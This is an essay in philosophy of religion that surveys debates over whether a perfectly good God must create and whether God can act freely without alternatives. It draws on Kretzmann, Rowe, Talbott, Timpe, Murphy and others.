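Kretzmann denies that the relations among the persons of the Trinity are enough to satisfy the principle that goodness spreads. In Aquinas's system, he says, the God whose essence is goodness itself is the triune God, which includes all three persons. If goodness by nature spreads beyond whatever has it, the goodness of the three together must still spread beyond them. Liccione answers that the principle is about final causes, and that the persons satisfy it by knowing and loving one another.

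Kretzmann and Liccione are each right about a different version of the principle. The Trinity is enough if goodness only has to be shared with someone, but not if it has to spread outside the being that has it or be shared as widely as possible. Plotinus's comparisons with light and heat favour Kretzmann's version, because the sun lights up other things. Arguments from love favour Liccione's, because two people who love each other are not selfish merely for having no children. The appeal to the Trinity helps only those who believe in it, so a Jewish or Muslim philosopher who accepts the first step of Kretzmann's argument needs a different answer.

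### Is God with a world better than God alone?

Menssen and Sullivan (1995), in *Must God Create?*, distinguish arguments like Kretzmann's, which they call Dionysian, from Leibnizian arguments, which say that God must do the best. They hold that neither kind succeeds. But a Leibnizian argument can also do without a best world. Skrzypek states one that he calls the General Necessitarian Argument:

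1. Someone who brings about one state of affairs when they could have brought about a better one does something less good than they could have done.
2. God together with any minimally good universe is better than God alone.
3. God cannot do anything less good than he could have done.
4. So God cannot remain alone.

As Skrzypek interprets them, Menssen and Sullivan attack the first premise. If there is an endless series of ever better universes, then whatever God does, he will bring about less than he could have, so doing less cannot always be a fault.

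Rowe objects that creating nothing would still be a worse choice than making even the least good universe. His objection suggests a way to repair the argument. If the options keep getting better without end, nobody can avoid choosing one that is worse than some other, but God can avoid choosing one that is worse than every other. If creating nothing is the worst option, the argument needs only the modest premise that God would not choose it.

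So the second premise matters most. Skrzypek rejects it because, on Korsgaard's view, a universe could make things better only for someone who would exist whether or not the universe did, and only God could meet that condition.

Skrzypek considers the objection that this gives God too much freedom. Suppose one universe is full of happy creatures and another is full of different creatures who suffer without hope of relief. Nobody except God exists in both, so on Korsgaard's view the miserable universe is not worse, and a perfectly good God seems free to create it. Skrzypek answers that God would have obligations to the creatures in it, perhaps obligations of justice, and could not meet them. Creating the miserable universe would therefore wrong its inhabitants, which rules it out even if it is no worse than the happy one.

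This answer works, but Skrzypek goes too far when he adds that none of the good universes would be better or worse than any other. Korsgaard allows comparisons between universes with the same inhabitants. If a thousand people would be content in one universe and the same thousand would flourish in another, the second is better for them. For any given group of creatures, then, God might still have to do the best he can. Skrzypek's argument preserves the freedom to create nothing but leaves part of the particular problem unsolved.

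Korsgaard's view also creates a difficulty for believers, because it allows comparisons only in terms of what is better for someone. Skrzypek acknowledges the worry that this would leave them unable to call God the best possible being, and many arguments for God's perfect goodness begin from that description.

One could also deny the second premise by claiming that nothing can add to the value of an infinite God, though Menssen and Sullivan reject this claim. Mawson shows that it is unreliable by imagining two worlds. In the first, an angel has always enjoyed the vision of God at a certain intensity, and in the second, the same angel has always enjoyed it at twice that intensity. Both worlds contain infinite bliss, yet the second is clearly better, so an infinite total does not prevent one world from being better than another.

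Mawson prefers to say that creating and not creating cannot be ranked. If God remained alone, reality would have a purity of value, because nothing in it would be less than perfect. Creation adds variety. Creatures can, for instance, struggle with temptation and do what they believe is right without being sure of it. God never does this, so creation contains a kind of goodness that God does not have. Mawson presents his view that the options cannot be ranked as a judgement about value and offers no argument for it. Rowe and Robert Adams both find it obvious that some created worlds would be better than none.

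### Reasons to create and reasons to create rather than not

If God with a world is no better than God alone, God seems to have no reason to create, which is the other horn of Lovejoy's dilemma. Skrzypek answers with a distinction he takes from Timothy O'Connor. A *contrastive* explanation gives a reason why someone did one thing rather than another, while a *non-contrastive* explanation gives only a good reason for what they did. God has a non-contrastive reason to create a universe, because it would be good for its inhabitants. God could also have had a good reason to remain alone, since that would have been good for him.

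Liccione had already used this idea against Lovejoy. God's reason to create, like the husband's reason for taking his wife to the cinema, need not be a reason to create rather than do something else. Liccione adopts Elizabeth Anscombe's phrase and says that God creates out of "sheer exuberance".

This avoids both sides of Lovejoy's dilemma, which assumed that a reason to create must favour creating over not creating. Cohoe adds that it need not violate the principle of sufficient reason, because there can be a good explanation of why some contrasts have no explanation. For example, if no collection of creatures is best, that explains why God had no decisive reason to make these creatures rather than others.

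Skrzypek goes further and says that demanding a fully contrastive explanation begs the question against God's freedom. He reasons that a perfectly rational God would always act on the best reasons, so a reason that favoured one option over all the others would leave God no choice. This shows that freedom to do otherwise is incompatible with decisive reasons. But a critic who asks why God created rather than not may doubt that God has such freedom, and is entitled to ask what the decision depended on.

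It is also easier to see how a reason could leave both options open when each has its own attractions, as the cinema and the home-cooked meal do. But there may be a reason to create and no reason not to.

In *Why Did The One Not Remain Within Itself?*, Johnston (2019) calls a reason *adequate* if the reasons for any alternative do not outweigh it, and *coercive* if it outweighs the reasons for every alternative. To create freely and rationally, God needs a reason that is adequate but not coercive. Johnston proposes that creating and remaining alone are two ways God can affirm his own unsurpassable goodness. God has an extra reason to create, with no matching reason not to, but Johnston argues that this does not give God *more* reason to create.

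He supports this with ideas from Georg Cantor, the founder of the mathematics of infinite sets. Adding a member to an infinite set does not make it larger in Cantor's sense. The whole numbers from 0 are no more numerous than the whole numbers from 1, because each number in the second list can be paired with the number just below it in the first:

- 1 with 0
- 2 with 1
- 3 with 2, and so on without end

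Presumably, then, if God already has infinite reason to affirm his goodness in either way, one more reason adds nothing to the total.

Mawson's angel suggests a difficulty, because size is not the only way to compare infinite collections. If one option has every advantage of another and one more, a rational person has grounds to choose it, even if both lists of advantages are infinite. Someone offered endless happiness, with or without a good dinner tonight, would still have a reason to choose the dinner, although the total is infinite either way. Johnston can reply that creating and remaining alone are different ways of affirming God's goodness, and that creating is no more remaining alone with something added than red is blue with something added. But the argument would then depend mainly on that difference and very little on the arithmetic.

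Mawson avoids the problem by giving God a reason for each option, purity for remaining alone and variety for creating. This is a more plausible account of free choice, provided that purity is worth preserving. Mawson also thinks some reasons make an act reasonable without requiring it, so God could decline to create even if creating were better.

### Does the traditional God have any reason to create?

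Mullins (2025), in *Omnisubjectivity, Divine Imagination, and the Particular Problem of Creation*, draws a different lesson from the general problem. He thinks the God of classical theism has no good reason to create, since nothing outside this God can influence him and he already has every value in himself. Yet a perfectly rational God always acts for a good reason. Mullins prefers a God whom creatures can affect, and who creates to bring about values that would not otherwise exist, such as the relationship between a creator and a creature.

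Mawson's point about struggling creatures casts doubt on part of this criticism. He defends the traditional view that God was free not to create, but denies that God already has every value in himself. If those two positions are consistent, a believer can say that God had a reason to create without saying that God can change.

Mullins's proposal makes God's reason to create easier to understand, but it also strengthens the case that God must create. If relationships with creatures are a great good, God can have them only by creating, and he is perfectly rational, it is hard to see why he would ever do without them. Mullins needs a reason against creating, or an account of reasons on which God may decline a great good. Otherwise his God will have a reason to create rather than not, and will be as certain to act on it as Leibniz's God is to choose the best.

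### If God must create, what is left to choose?

Kretzmann allowed that God must create something because he thought God would still be free to choose what. O'Connor (2022) takes a broadly similar position in *Why the One Did Not Remain Within Itself*, a reply to Johnston. According to Cohoe, O'Connor accepts that God inevitably creates something and holds that God has infinitely many ways of doing so.

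Cohoe doubts that the necessity can stop there. O'Connor thinks that a creation would be deficient if it contained no creatures able to bear God's image and receive his generosity, so a universe containing only molluscs might not be good enough. O'Connor also thinks that God wants to make things better for any sentient creatures. Cohoe argues that perfect union with God is best for such creatures, so God would have to create beings capable of that union and do everything possible to bring each of them to it. God could choose among countless ways of doing this, but all of them would end in the same union.

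Some philosophers welcome this result. Nevin Climenhaga holds that God will keep creating creatures who can know and love him, and will ensure that they all achieve moral perfection and full communion with him. Cohoe objects that salvation then looks like something God has to provide rather than a gift.

Aquinas asks less of God, who in his view owes each creature only what its nature requires. If God makes a mollusc, for example, he should put it where it can feed, grow and reproduce. But Aquinas also says that the happiness of creatures united with God has a kind of infinite dignity, and Cohoe thinks this creates a difficulty for him too. An ordinary statue expresses only part of a sculptor's art. If a sculptor could make a living statue that, through its connection with him, came to express every shape sculpture can produce, making it would seem better than making any number of ordinary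 ones. Cohoe notes that one could resist the comparison by denying that a limited creature gains infinite value from union with an infinitely good being.

His argument is also a serious problem for Kretzmann. If God's goodness must be shared, it is hard to see why sharing a little of it should be enough. The reason to create something rather than nothing seems equally a reason to create more and better things.

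Mullins describes panentheists as one group who accept this. They hold that the universe is in some sense in God, and most of them believe that God has never existed without a universe. According to Mullins, a standard panentheist answer to both problems of creation is that the greatest good must produce all the other good things it can. This is close to the principle of plenitude that Lovejoy found in Aquinas, and it leaves God no choice. Liccione's objection to Lovejoy, that some things possible separately are not possible together, applies here too. The same island cannot be both an untouched wilderness and a crowded city at once, though either might be good. Unless God makes a separate universe for every combination, he has to choose which good things to create.

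Mullins suggests a reason that could guide the selection: God's central purpose might be friendship with as many human beings as possible, which would rule out universes where human life could not arise. To choose among the rest, God could imagine what it would be like for each possible creature to live in each universe. Mullins adapts this proposal from Linda Zagzebski, who argues that God fully grasps every conscious state from the point of view of the one who has it. She first explained this as perfect empathy, but Mullins objects that before creation there is nobody to empathise with. God could still imagine the lives of possible creatures, and so see that one universe would contain too much suffering, or that another would offer a greater variety of human experience.

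Mullins claims only that imagination would supply part of the answer. It would give God a better understanding of his options, but wouldn't by itself give him more freedom. If God saw that one universe would be best for its inhabitants and for his friendship with them, perfect goodness might again leave him no alternative. If several universes still seemed equally good, even knowing perfectly what it would be like to live in them would not show him which to create.

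## Rowe and his critics: is freedom possible without alternatives?

Kretzmann and Mullins both wanted to leave God some choice, but William Rowe argued that a perfectly good God has none wherever one option is best. In *Can God Be Free?* (2004), he turned the difficulty he found in Leibniz and Clarke into a general argument against the traditional idea of God. If exactly one possible world is the best, then by the six-step argument God necessarily creates it. An agent who could not have refrained is not free, so God does not create it freely. Rowe adds that people owe thanks for a benefit only if the giver acted freely, so nobody owes God thanks for creating the world.

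Rowe argues that if for every world there is a better one, the creator is not perfectly good. Robert Adams argues that God need not create the best world. He claims that a God who created a lesser one would wrong nobody, since the better creatures God passed over would never exist to have a complaint.

Senor sides with Rowe against Adams. He thinks that if one world had the greatest overall value and God could make it, only a defect in God's will could explain God's making a different one. But he doubts that there is a single best world, because adding a blade of grass that makes no difference to the supposed best world's value would produce a second world tied with it. Rowe answers that God would then necessarily create one of the tied worlds, and choosing whether to include a blade of grass would indeed give God little freedom. Senor therefore mainly argues against the claim that freedom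 requires the power to refrain.

He also thinks Rowe exaggerates what follows from the argument. Rowe says that if the creator is not perfectly good, God does not exist. But a girl who discovers at seven that her parents are neither all-knowing nor morally perfect still has parents. Believers could likewise decide they were wrong about one of God's attributes and still believe in God. They would have to choose which attribute to give up, and Rowe thinks that if they give up God's freedom, they must also give up thanking God.

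### Why God might be free without alternatives

Senor asks how a God with the traditional attributes comes to act. Because God knows everything, he knows which option is best. Because he is good, he wants to take it and has no selfish wish to do otherwise. Because he is rational, he forms the intention to take it, and nothing outside him can stop him. So God will take the best option, but it is hard to find the step at which he loses his freedom. Senor adds that God has "effective choice", meaning he would create if he willed to and refrain if he willed to. Since God also has no prehistory and no compulsions, his inability to refrain is only an inability to act against what he has every reason to do. Senor does not see why freedom should require the possibility of being irrational.

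Someone can have effective choice about an act and still be unable to choose it. A woman who is terrified of dogs would stroke the dog if she chose to, but her terror keeps her from choosing to. Kittle makes a similar complaint about other accounts on which God has the power to do what he never could do. They define the power by leaving out the features of God that make his act inevitable. The case for God's freedom therefore has to rest mostly on the absence of prior causes and compulsions.

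Talbott (2009) claims in *God, Freedom, and Human Agency* that a perfect God would be the freest of all possible beings. God's most important acts come from an inner necessity, but they express his own correct judgement, have no sufficient cause outside him and do not depend on chance. Talbott suspects that alternatives often introduce chance. Suppose someone has a reason to accept a job and a reason to refuse it, and could have done either in exactly the same circumstances. She acts for a reason whichever she does, but nothing seems to explain why that reason prevailed, whereas a decisive reason would explain God's choice.

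Gaining an alternative can even be a sign of lost freedom. Talbott imagines a young man with schizophrenia who is standing in the kitchen with a knife when he comes to believe that his mother is an invader from space. He could now either kill her or leave her alone, whereas without the delusion he could not have brought himself to harm her, so he has gained an option but is less free. A mother who finds it unthinkable to abandon her baby has one option fewer than a callous mother, but few people would say that she looks after the baby unfreely.

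Rowe answered with the example of a boy whose teacher gives him an electric shock whenever he fails to say "Yes sir!" to an order. Eventually the boy cannot help saying it, and nobody would call him free. Talbott agrees, but points out that the boy, as Rowe describes him, has made no judgement about what to say. An alcoholic who thinks it best to refuse a drink but cannot refuse it is unfree because he cannot follow his own judgement, whereas the mother is unable to act against hers. Talbott extends Rowe's story to show the difference. The boy learns what the teacher has done to him and joins a plot to expose it, which requires him to keep saying "Yes sir!" for several weeks. He wants the plot to succeed so badly that he could not do otherwise, and meanwhile the conditioning wears off. He now seems to say the words freely, though he could not have kept silent at any point.

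Rowe explained such cases differently. Odysseus has his men tie him to the mast so that he cannot follow the sirens' song. Once tied, he is not freely staying on the ship, but he deserves credit for staying because he gave the order. In the same way, Rowe says, a man who could never bring himself to torture his wife may deserve credit because he once freely chose to spend his life with her. If someone deserves credit for an inevitable good act only because of an earlier choice, God cannot deserve any, since he never made a choice that caused him to be good.

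Talbott replies that people rarely foresee how their choices will change their characters. Someone who works hard to have integrity may end up rigid and self-righteous. The loving mother may never have chosen her love, so he locates her freedom in the reasonable judgement she makes now. His account of her seems better, because nobody would think less of her care for the baby if they learned that her love had come easily.

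In a passage that Talbott quotes, Edward Wierenga suggests that people came to think freedom requires alternatives because the requirement serves as a rough test for the wrong kind of prior conditions. When human beings could not have done otherwise, the reason is often something like coercion or manipulation. The test is useful but fallible, since a person may lack alternatives for some other reason. On this account, people don't need the test for God, because they already know that his acts come from his own nature.

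### Creatures whom something else determines

Several defenders of this view would not extend it to humans whose acts were equally inevitable. A woman could have effective choice and be free of compulsions even if events long before her birth had settled everything she did. But Senor also requires for freedom that nothing settled the act before the agent existed, so he can hold that God is free without alternatives and still deny that people would be free if determinism were true.

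Talbott also says that an act is free only if nothing outside the agent is sufficient to cause it, but he is less sure that this adds a separate requirement. He thinks that an agent acts freely if it reasonably judges what is best and acts for that reason. It remains uncertain whether anyone could really reason in a universe where causes already present in the year 1500 had fixed every later belief. Talbott imagines Suzie Determined, whom outside causes have made perfectly rational, and holds that she is free if her own powers of reasoning can still control what she does.

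Timpe, in *The Best Thing in Life is Free*, gives more weight to how an agent came to have its character. Creatures depend on something else for their existence, so a character that God or nature gave them would not truly be their own. They make a character their own through earlier, undetermined choices. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash he can no longer avoid, because he was in control when he got drunk. Similarly, the saints in heaven can be free even though they can no longer sin, because their own choices helped make them unable to sin. God does not need such a history, since nobody gave him his character.

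Jesse Couenhoven draws no such line between God and creatures. Following Augustine, he holds that freedom is loving what is good in the way that suits one's nature, and that it is compatible with determinism. Kittle suspects that this describes a flourishing life rather than control over one's acts, since water can flow freely down a channel without controlling where it goes.

Kittle thinks Timpe's account goes wrong by focusing on causes *outside* the agent. He gives the example of Klara, a kleptomaniac whose condition arose from chance processes within her. Nothing outside her caused it, but she is not responsible for her thefts. A defender of the source view might reply that this is because kleptomania is a disorder, so Kittle adds Colin, whose trait makes him give money to charity. Kittle concludes that any determination removes freedom unless it goes back to an undetermined exercise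 of the agent's own will. Drunk drivers' responsibility has to be traced to an earlier choice because they are not in control when they crash, not because they are created beings. God has no such earlier choice, so Kittle classes Timpe as a compatibilist about God, whatever label Timpe prefers.

The objection is serious, but Klara's and Colin's traits seem to bypass their judgement, and this difference from God may matter. Colin finds himself picking up the phone, whereas God acts because he sees that something is good. A fairer comparison would be someone whose goodness had no outside cause and who always acted on a correct view of what was best.

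### Bonnie Chance

The philosopher Wes Morriston supplied such a person in a 2006 reply to Wierenga. Bonnie Chance is a finite being who comes into existence by pure chance, with no cause at all. Her nature never lets her choose what she sees to be less than the best. The argument is roughly this:

1. Nothing outside Bonnie determines what she does.
2. But she is "stuck" with a nature that prevents her from going wrong.
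3. So her nature is responsible for her good behaviour and she is not, which means that she does not act freely.
4. God's nature determines God just as much as Bonnie's nature determines her.
5. So the absence of outside causes is not enough to make God free.

Morriston admits that Bonnie may be impossible, but he thinks this does not matter because the example is only meant to distinguish freedom from the absence of outside causes.

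Talbott answers that nobody thought the absence of outside causes was enough for freedom. But if an agent also has perfect rationality and the power to act on it, he cannot think what further freedom a rational agent could want. By that standard Bonnie is free. Nothing explains why she exists, but her actions have a good explanation: she sees what is best and does it for that reason. Morriston objected in correspondence that this is only the nearest explanation of her acts, not the ultimate one. Talbott replies that it is the ultimate one, because her existence has no explanation and so there is nothing further back.

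He is right about where the explanation ends, but an explanation can end at something that is not free. If a working clock came into existence by chance, its mechanism would fully explain the time it showed. Bonnie differs from the clock because she understands what she is doing. The disagreement is over whether acting on that understanding makes her the author of her acts when she had no part in becoming someone who understands so well. Even if Morriston is right about Bonnie, God's position may differ from hers, and philosophers have given three reasons to think it does.

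If God is identical with God's nature, it makes no sense to say that God's nature, rather than God, decides what God does. According to Talbott, Morriston himself suggested that this doctrine, divine simplicity, would solve the problem if it were coherent. That condition is hard to meet, since Aquinas's version makes trouble for the claim that God could have willed something else. Talbott thinks a more modest claim is enough. The individual who is God could not have been less than perfectly good, so nobody can separate God from the sources of his acts. Either claim would rule out God's nature as a rival author of those acts, but neither gives God any say over what he is like, which was the point of calling him stuck.

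Talbott also distinguishes a person's character from a thing's essence. Character includes traits such as honesty, which can help cause an act, as when it keeps a man from lying. An essence is the set of properties a thing could not lack, and such a set is an abstract object, like a number. God's goodness belongs to his essence, which can no more make him act than the number seven can. This shows that nothing causes God to act, but something can be settled without being caused. A triangle's essence does not cause its angles to add up to two right angles, yet they could not have added up to anything else. God also has actual love and knowledge, which are not abstract and do explain what he does. Talbott replies that God's nature in this concrete sense is simply God, and so returns to the claim of identity.

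**God causes God's own nature.** Thomas Morris and Christopher Menzel hold that numbers, properties and necessary truths all depend on God's thinking, including the properties that make up God's nature. God would then be the source of his own goodness, as Plotinus's One is what it wills to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. Morriston argues that God would already need a nature that enabled him to create his nature, which would make it part of its own cause. Michael Bergmann and Jan Cover similarly argue that God would have to use his causal power in order to come to have it. Rowe adds that even if the idea made sense, God has the same nature in every possible world and so never had a choice about which nature to cause. Someone who already thinks freedom doesn't require alternatives can ignore Rowe's objection. The charge of circularity is harder to answer,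 and it makes this the least promising of the three replies.

William Alston avoids the problem by denying that anything, including God's own states, determines what God does. He must then explain why God never does wrong. Clarke's explanation was that God's will always follows God's judgement without being caused to.

### Thanks and praise

Daeley (2017) notes that Rowe and others have charged that this defense of God's freedom endangers other ideas fundamental to theism. For Rowe, one of these is gratitude to God.

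Edwards had argued that God deserves the highest praise for a goodness he cannot avoid. Senor makes the case easier to defend by distinguishing praise, which believers give God for who he is, from thanks, which they give him for what he has done. God deserves praise because he is the source of everything and yet treats flawed creatures with fairness, mercy and love. Power alone would not deserve praise, since a tyrant might have it too. A woman who risks her life to save a child deserves another kind of praise, for something she did. Even if God could not earn that kind, worship would still make sense.

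Senor illustrates thanks with the example of a generous aunt who keeps sending presents. She cannot really resist, because of her upbringing, her strong religious convictions and her belief in giving to family. Nobody who knew this would feel excused from thanking her. He adds a selfish uncle who gives a present mainly to reduce his tax bill. Even the uncle is owed thanks, provided he could see that the present would be useful.

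The example of the uncle proves less than the example of the aunt. If people owe thanks to anyone who knowingly benefits them, whatever the motive, then thanking God could be little more than good manners. The aunt cares about the person she is helping, as believers say God does. Rowe could reply that she probably chose, at some stage, to become someone who cannot resist giving. But people usually thank their relatives for being kind without asking how they became so.

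Michael Bergmann and Jan Cover try to save thanks without deciding whether God is free. Timpe sets out the argument they oppose:

1. If God is essentially perfectly good, his good acts are not free.
2. Nobody deserves thanks for an act that was not free.
3. So an essentially good God deserves no thanks for his good acts.

Bergmann and Cover reject the second premise. On their view, God is responsible for an act if he does it for the right reasons and causes it himself, and this responsibility is enough to make him worthy of thanks. He causes an act himself only if he uses his power and nothing distinct from him, including his character, causes him to use it. They find it implausible that God would not be responsible for an act he brought about in this way merely because he could not have refrained.

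Their disagreement with Timpe is largely about the word "free". Timpe uses it for whatever control responsibility requires, and he thinks they use it for the ability to do otherwise. They and Timpe agree about what God does and why God deserves thanks. The dispute with Rowe is more substantive, because Rowe thinks an agent truly causes an act only if it also had the power not to cause it.

Anyone who gives God moral credit for acts he could not avoid faces a difficulty about blame. Senor imagines Adolf, whose essential character makes him commit mass murder whenever he has the chance. Senor says that Adolf is not a good person, but is not to blame because he could not have been different. By the same reasoning, God would be good but would deserve no moral credit. The philosopher Susan Wolf offers one way out. As Talbott explains her view, responsibility requires the ability to do the right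 thing for the right reasons, but not the ability to do wrong. God has that ability and Adolf lacks it, so God can deserve praise although Adolf does not deserve blame.

Keller, in *On Perfect Goodness*, tries to show that no amount of ingenuity will give God enough credit:

1. Suppose that A and B both do the best thing they can. A does it necessarily, while B could have refrained.
2. B deserves more moral credit for the act than A.
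3. A being that is perfectly good by nature always does the best necessarily.
4. So someone else could deserve more credit than that being for the same act.
5. But nothing can surpass perfect goodness.
6. So the idea of a being that is perfectly good by nature is incoherent.

Keller assumes that the relevant kind of goodness has to be praiseworthy. He compares God to a rock, which also does exactly what its nature requires, and which nobody praises for rolling down a hill. He admits that the comparison is exaggerated.

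Keller considers an objection based on Aristotle, who ranked people who do right without a struggle above those who have to control themselves. God, who never has to struggle, might rank higher still. Keller replies that Aristotle thought human beings deserve praise for their virtues because they have to acquire them. If someone were simply born with a virtue, we could admire it, as we admire beauty or strength, but it would be wrong to praise the person for it.

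The argument depends on what perfection has to include. Keller compares a woman who finds murder inconceivable with a man who is strongly tempted to kill and resists. Keller values the woman's character more highly but gives the man more credit for resisting. He says that moral perfection requires the highest degree of admirableness, including the kind that comes from overcoming temptation. This is doubtful, because someone who has never been ill can have perfect health, even though recovering from a serious illness is an achievement.

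The argument is harder to dismiss when it doesn't involve temptation. Suppose two equally kind people help a stranger for the same reason. Neither wants to walk away, but only one has the power to. Keller thinks the power itself earns that person more credit. Talbott would say that it is only a power to act without a good reason, and it is hard to see how such a power, if unused, could make anyone's kindness more valuable.

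### A double standard?

Many believers who defend a God without alternatives also say that human beings need them. According to Alvin Plantinga's free will defence, God may have permitted evil because he could not create people capable of moral good without giving them significant freedom, which includes the power to do wrong. Plantinga also defends an argument for God's existence that requires God to be perfectly good in every possible world. Morriston (1985) objected that Plantinga could not have both. *Reply to Morriston's Objection to Plantinga's Free Will Defense* presents the conflict along these lines:

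1. God is perfectly good in every possible world, so there is no possible world in which he does wrong.
2. An agent has significant freedom only if there is a possible world in which it does wrong.
3. So God does not have significant freedom.
4. According to the free will defence, moral goodness requires significant freedom.
5. So God is not morally good, which contradicts the first step.

The obvious reply is that step 4 should apply only to creatures. Morriston (2000), in *What is so good about moral freedom?*, asks what would justify exempting God. If the ability to choose between good and evil is so valuable in human beings, God's lack of it seems to be a grave defect. But if lacking it doesn't make God any worse, perhaps human beings would have been better off without it too.

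Timpe answers that the ability to do wrong is valuable only as a means. Creatures need it while they are forming characters of their own, a view close to Rogers's reading of Anselm. Once they can no longer want to do evil, they lose nothing by being unable to do it. God never had to form a character, so he never needed this ability. Timpe also borrows an argument from Mawson that it would be a liability for God, since it would only enable him to do what he has most reason not to do, and an all-powerful being never needs to do wrong to get what he wants.

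This requires an explanation of why God would give anyone such a liability. *Reply to Morriston* addresses Morriston's suggestion that believers could adopt Aquinas's view that the ability to do evil is no real power only if they gave up the free will defence. Timpe hopes to keep the defence, on the grounds that a liability can be worth having for a time if it is the only way to get something good.

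Morriston tests the claim that creatures are a special case by imagining two groups of people who are good by nature and unable to choose evil. Something outside the first group, the alphas, made them that way, perhaps their upbringing or a benevolent God. The second group, the betas, simply came into existence, as Bonnie did. Morriston thinks it would be absurd to praise the betas and not the alphas. Timpe agrees that the two groups should be treated alike, but he says that neither is responsible for its good acts, because neither has the right kind of history. He adds a third group, the gammas, whom God created able to do wrong but who have since lost that ability through their own free choices. A gamma might be exactly like an alpha today and still be responsible when the alpha is not.

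God, however, seems to have more in common with the betas than with the gammas. Nobody made the betas good, they cannot choose evil, and they never formed their own characters, and the same is true of God. Timpe replies that the betas happen to be good, whereas God is good essentially. But being unable to lack a trait would normally give someone less say in having it. Timpe could appeal to divine simplicity, which he is inclined to accept, and say that God's character is God himself.

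Talbott does not have this problem, because he thinks Bonnie is free and can say the same about the betas. His difficulty is with the alphas. If Suzie Determined would be free as long as she could really reason, then a benevolent God could apparently have made a world of free creatures who never did wrong. Talbott replies that a God who determined everything people did might leave them with no agency at all. But God would not have to control each act of an alpha if he made alphas that always saw what was best and never preferred anything else, which is how Talbott describes God.

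He has also suggested that, for all anyone knows, God could not create rational creatures without starting them off in ignorance and confusion. That would explain why there are no alphas. It would also change the free will defence, because the way created minds have to develop, rather than the value of being able to do wrong, would justify the risk of evil.

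## Reasons that permit without requiring

Anyone who rejects the source view but still thinks God is free has to show that God has real alternatives. One strategy is to deny that perfect goodness settles every choice. Adams did this when he argued that a gracious God could create a less excellent world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his comparison with a man who does nothing wrong or irrational in breeding goldfish, even though he could have bred more excellent animals, such as cats or dogs. Erik Wielenberg replied that a virtuous agent pursues valuable things in proportion to their value, so a God who passed over a better world would lack a virtue, however gracious he was. A defender of alternatives therefore has to explain how God can see that an option is better without being required to choose it.

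### Murphy's two kinds of reason

In *God's Own Ethics* (2017), the American philosopher Mark Murphy distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that only justify it. If someone has a requiring reason and nothing counts against it, they make a mistake by not acting on it. A promise to meet a friend is normally a requiring reason. A justifying reason makes an act sensible, but someone who ignores it makes no mistake. The pleasure of playing the piano is a good reason to learn, yet people who never learn are not being unreasonable.

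Murphy thinks the well-being of creatures gives God only justifying reasons. In a reply to a critic, Murphy, in *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*, says that an absolutely perfect being never intends evil, but "may, but need not, promote creaturely well-being". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. God is the source of all goodness.
2. Creatures are good only because they share in God's goodness.
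3. So creation adds good things to reality but no further goodness.
4. So God can leave creatures uncreated, or their lives unimproved, without failing to respond properly to goodness.

If this is right, step 2 of the six-step argument is false, because a perfectly good being need not do the best it can. Menssen and Sullivan worried that creation would be worthless if creatures added no value. Murphy can answer that a justifying reason is still a good reason, so creating has a point even though not creating would not have been a mistake.

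In *Divine Holiness and Divine Action* (2021), Murphy adds that God's perfection gives him requiring reasons to keep his distance from limited beings, and that these reasons are stronger the more limited the creature and the more intimate the relationship. God's love for creatures can justify coming close to them anyway, but never requires it. If creating something already counts as a relationship of this kind, God has a reason to create and also a reason not to create, which Kretzmann's critics had trouble finding.

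### Would such a God be perfectly good?

Murphy's God sees a reason to help creatures, so he is not wholly indifferent to them, but he could ignore that reason even when helping would require no sacrifice. Suppose a doctor could cure a dying child by nodding. Most people would say she is required to nod. They usually excuse someone for not helping because helping would have been dangerous or expensive, or would have meant giving up something important. God faces none of these burdens, so ordinary examples of optional kindness give Murphy little support.

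Murphy denies that perfect goodness includes moral perfection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. He can therefore agree that the doctor must nod, while denying that the same standard applies to God. This position is consistent, but it makes God's goodness very different from the goodness believers thank him for. On this account, a God who let every creature live in misery but never intended their misery might still be perfect.

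Murphy uses the account to answer the argument from evil. If nothing requires God to prevent suffering, suffering is not evidence that there is no God. Wilson, in *Murphy’s Anselmian theism and the problem of evil*, objects that this would also undermine probabilistic arguments *for* God's existence. For example, someone might argue that a universe with conscious life is evidence for God because a good God would make one. But if God has no requiring reason to make such a universe, it is hard to say whether he would.

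Wilson's other objection bears directly on freedom. Even if God has only justifying reasons to help creatures, he may be more strongly motivated to help them than not to. A father does not have to read his daughter a third bedtime story, but if he loves reading to her, is not tired and has nothing else to do, he will read it. God is never tired or busy. If God always does what he is most motivated to do, he will help every time, and the permission not to help gives him no alternative. Murphy therefore has to show that God's motivation, and not just his duty, leaves him free not to help.

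I find Murphy's view more plausible for the decision to create than for the treatment of existing creatures. Before creation nobody is in need, so God would not neglect anyone by creating nothing. But a God who creates a child and then ignores the child's suffering is much harder to call perfectly good. Murphy's distinction could still leave God free not to create, which is the freedom believers have most wanted to defend.

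### How God might settle an open choice

Having more than one course of action is not enough for a real choice. Pruss (2010), in *Choice and incommensurability*, imagines someone who can save a stranger's life by donating a kidney. The donor could keep both kidneys, give one or give both. Giving both would kill the donor and help the stranger no more than giving one. A sane donor considers only the other two options, because the reasons for giving one kidney completely dominate the reasons for giving both. Pruss takes this to support the view that people choose only between options that no single scale can rank, though he admits he has not ruled out choices between equal options.

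Ruth Chang's example of two philosophers, Eunice and Janice, shows how worlds might be hard to rank. Eunice might be more original and Janice clearer, and there may be no single correct way to weigh originality against clarity. Likewise, one world might contain more beauty and another more courage. Pruss says in *Selected Papers and Essays* that massive incommensurability of this sort helps explain how God freely decides which world to make.

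God would then have a good reason for each world but no decisive reason for any. Philosophers have suggested four ways he could still choose one.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking in 1977. People choose when they take something because they prefer it, and pick when they take one of several things without preferring it. A shopper who wants soup and picks one of many identical tins has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take that one. Clarke's God could arrange equal particles in the same way. *God's problem of multiple choice* (2005) points out that the usual worry about equally good worlds assumes a kind of divine paralysis, like that of the donkey between two haystacks, and people avoid it by picking.

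God could have a great many alternatives to pick from. Mawson thinks it very plausible that there are infinitely many universes that differ from ours only in some minor way that does not affect their value. But picking suits a choice between tins of soup better than it suits Teresa's choice between Calcutta and the opera, because someone who picked a whole life that way would seem not to have understood what was at stake.

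**Brute preference.** Brian Leftow suggests that God might simply like one world more than another. He grants that God may have no reason for the preference, but thinks it is more rational to follow a preference than to ignore it and choose arbitrarily. Someone who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate cannot justify the preference, but would be silly to choose between them by tossing a coin.

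In a 2016 paper, Pruss proposes that certain features of a world might impress God. Being impressed is a response to something good in the world itself, unlike a brute preference. Pruss thinks it can explain why God chose this world over other worlds.

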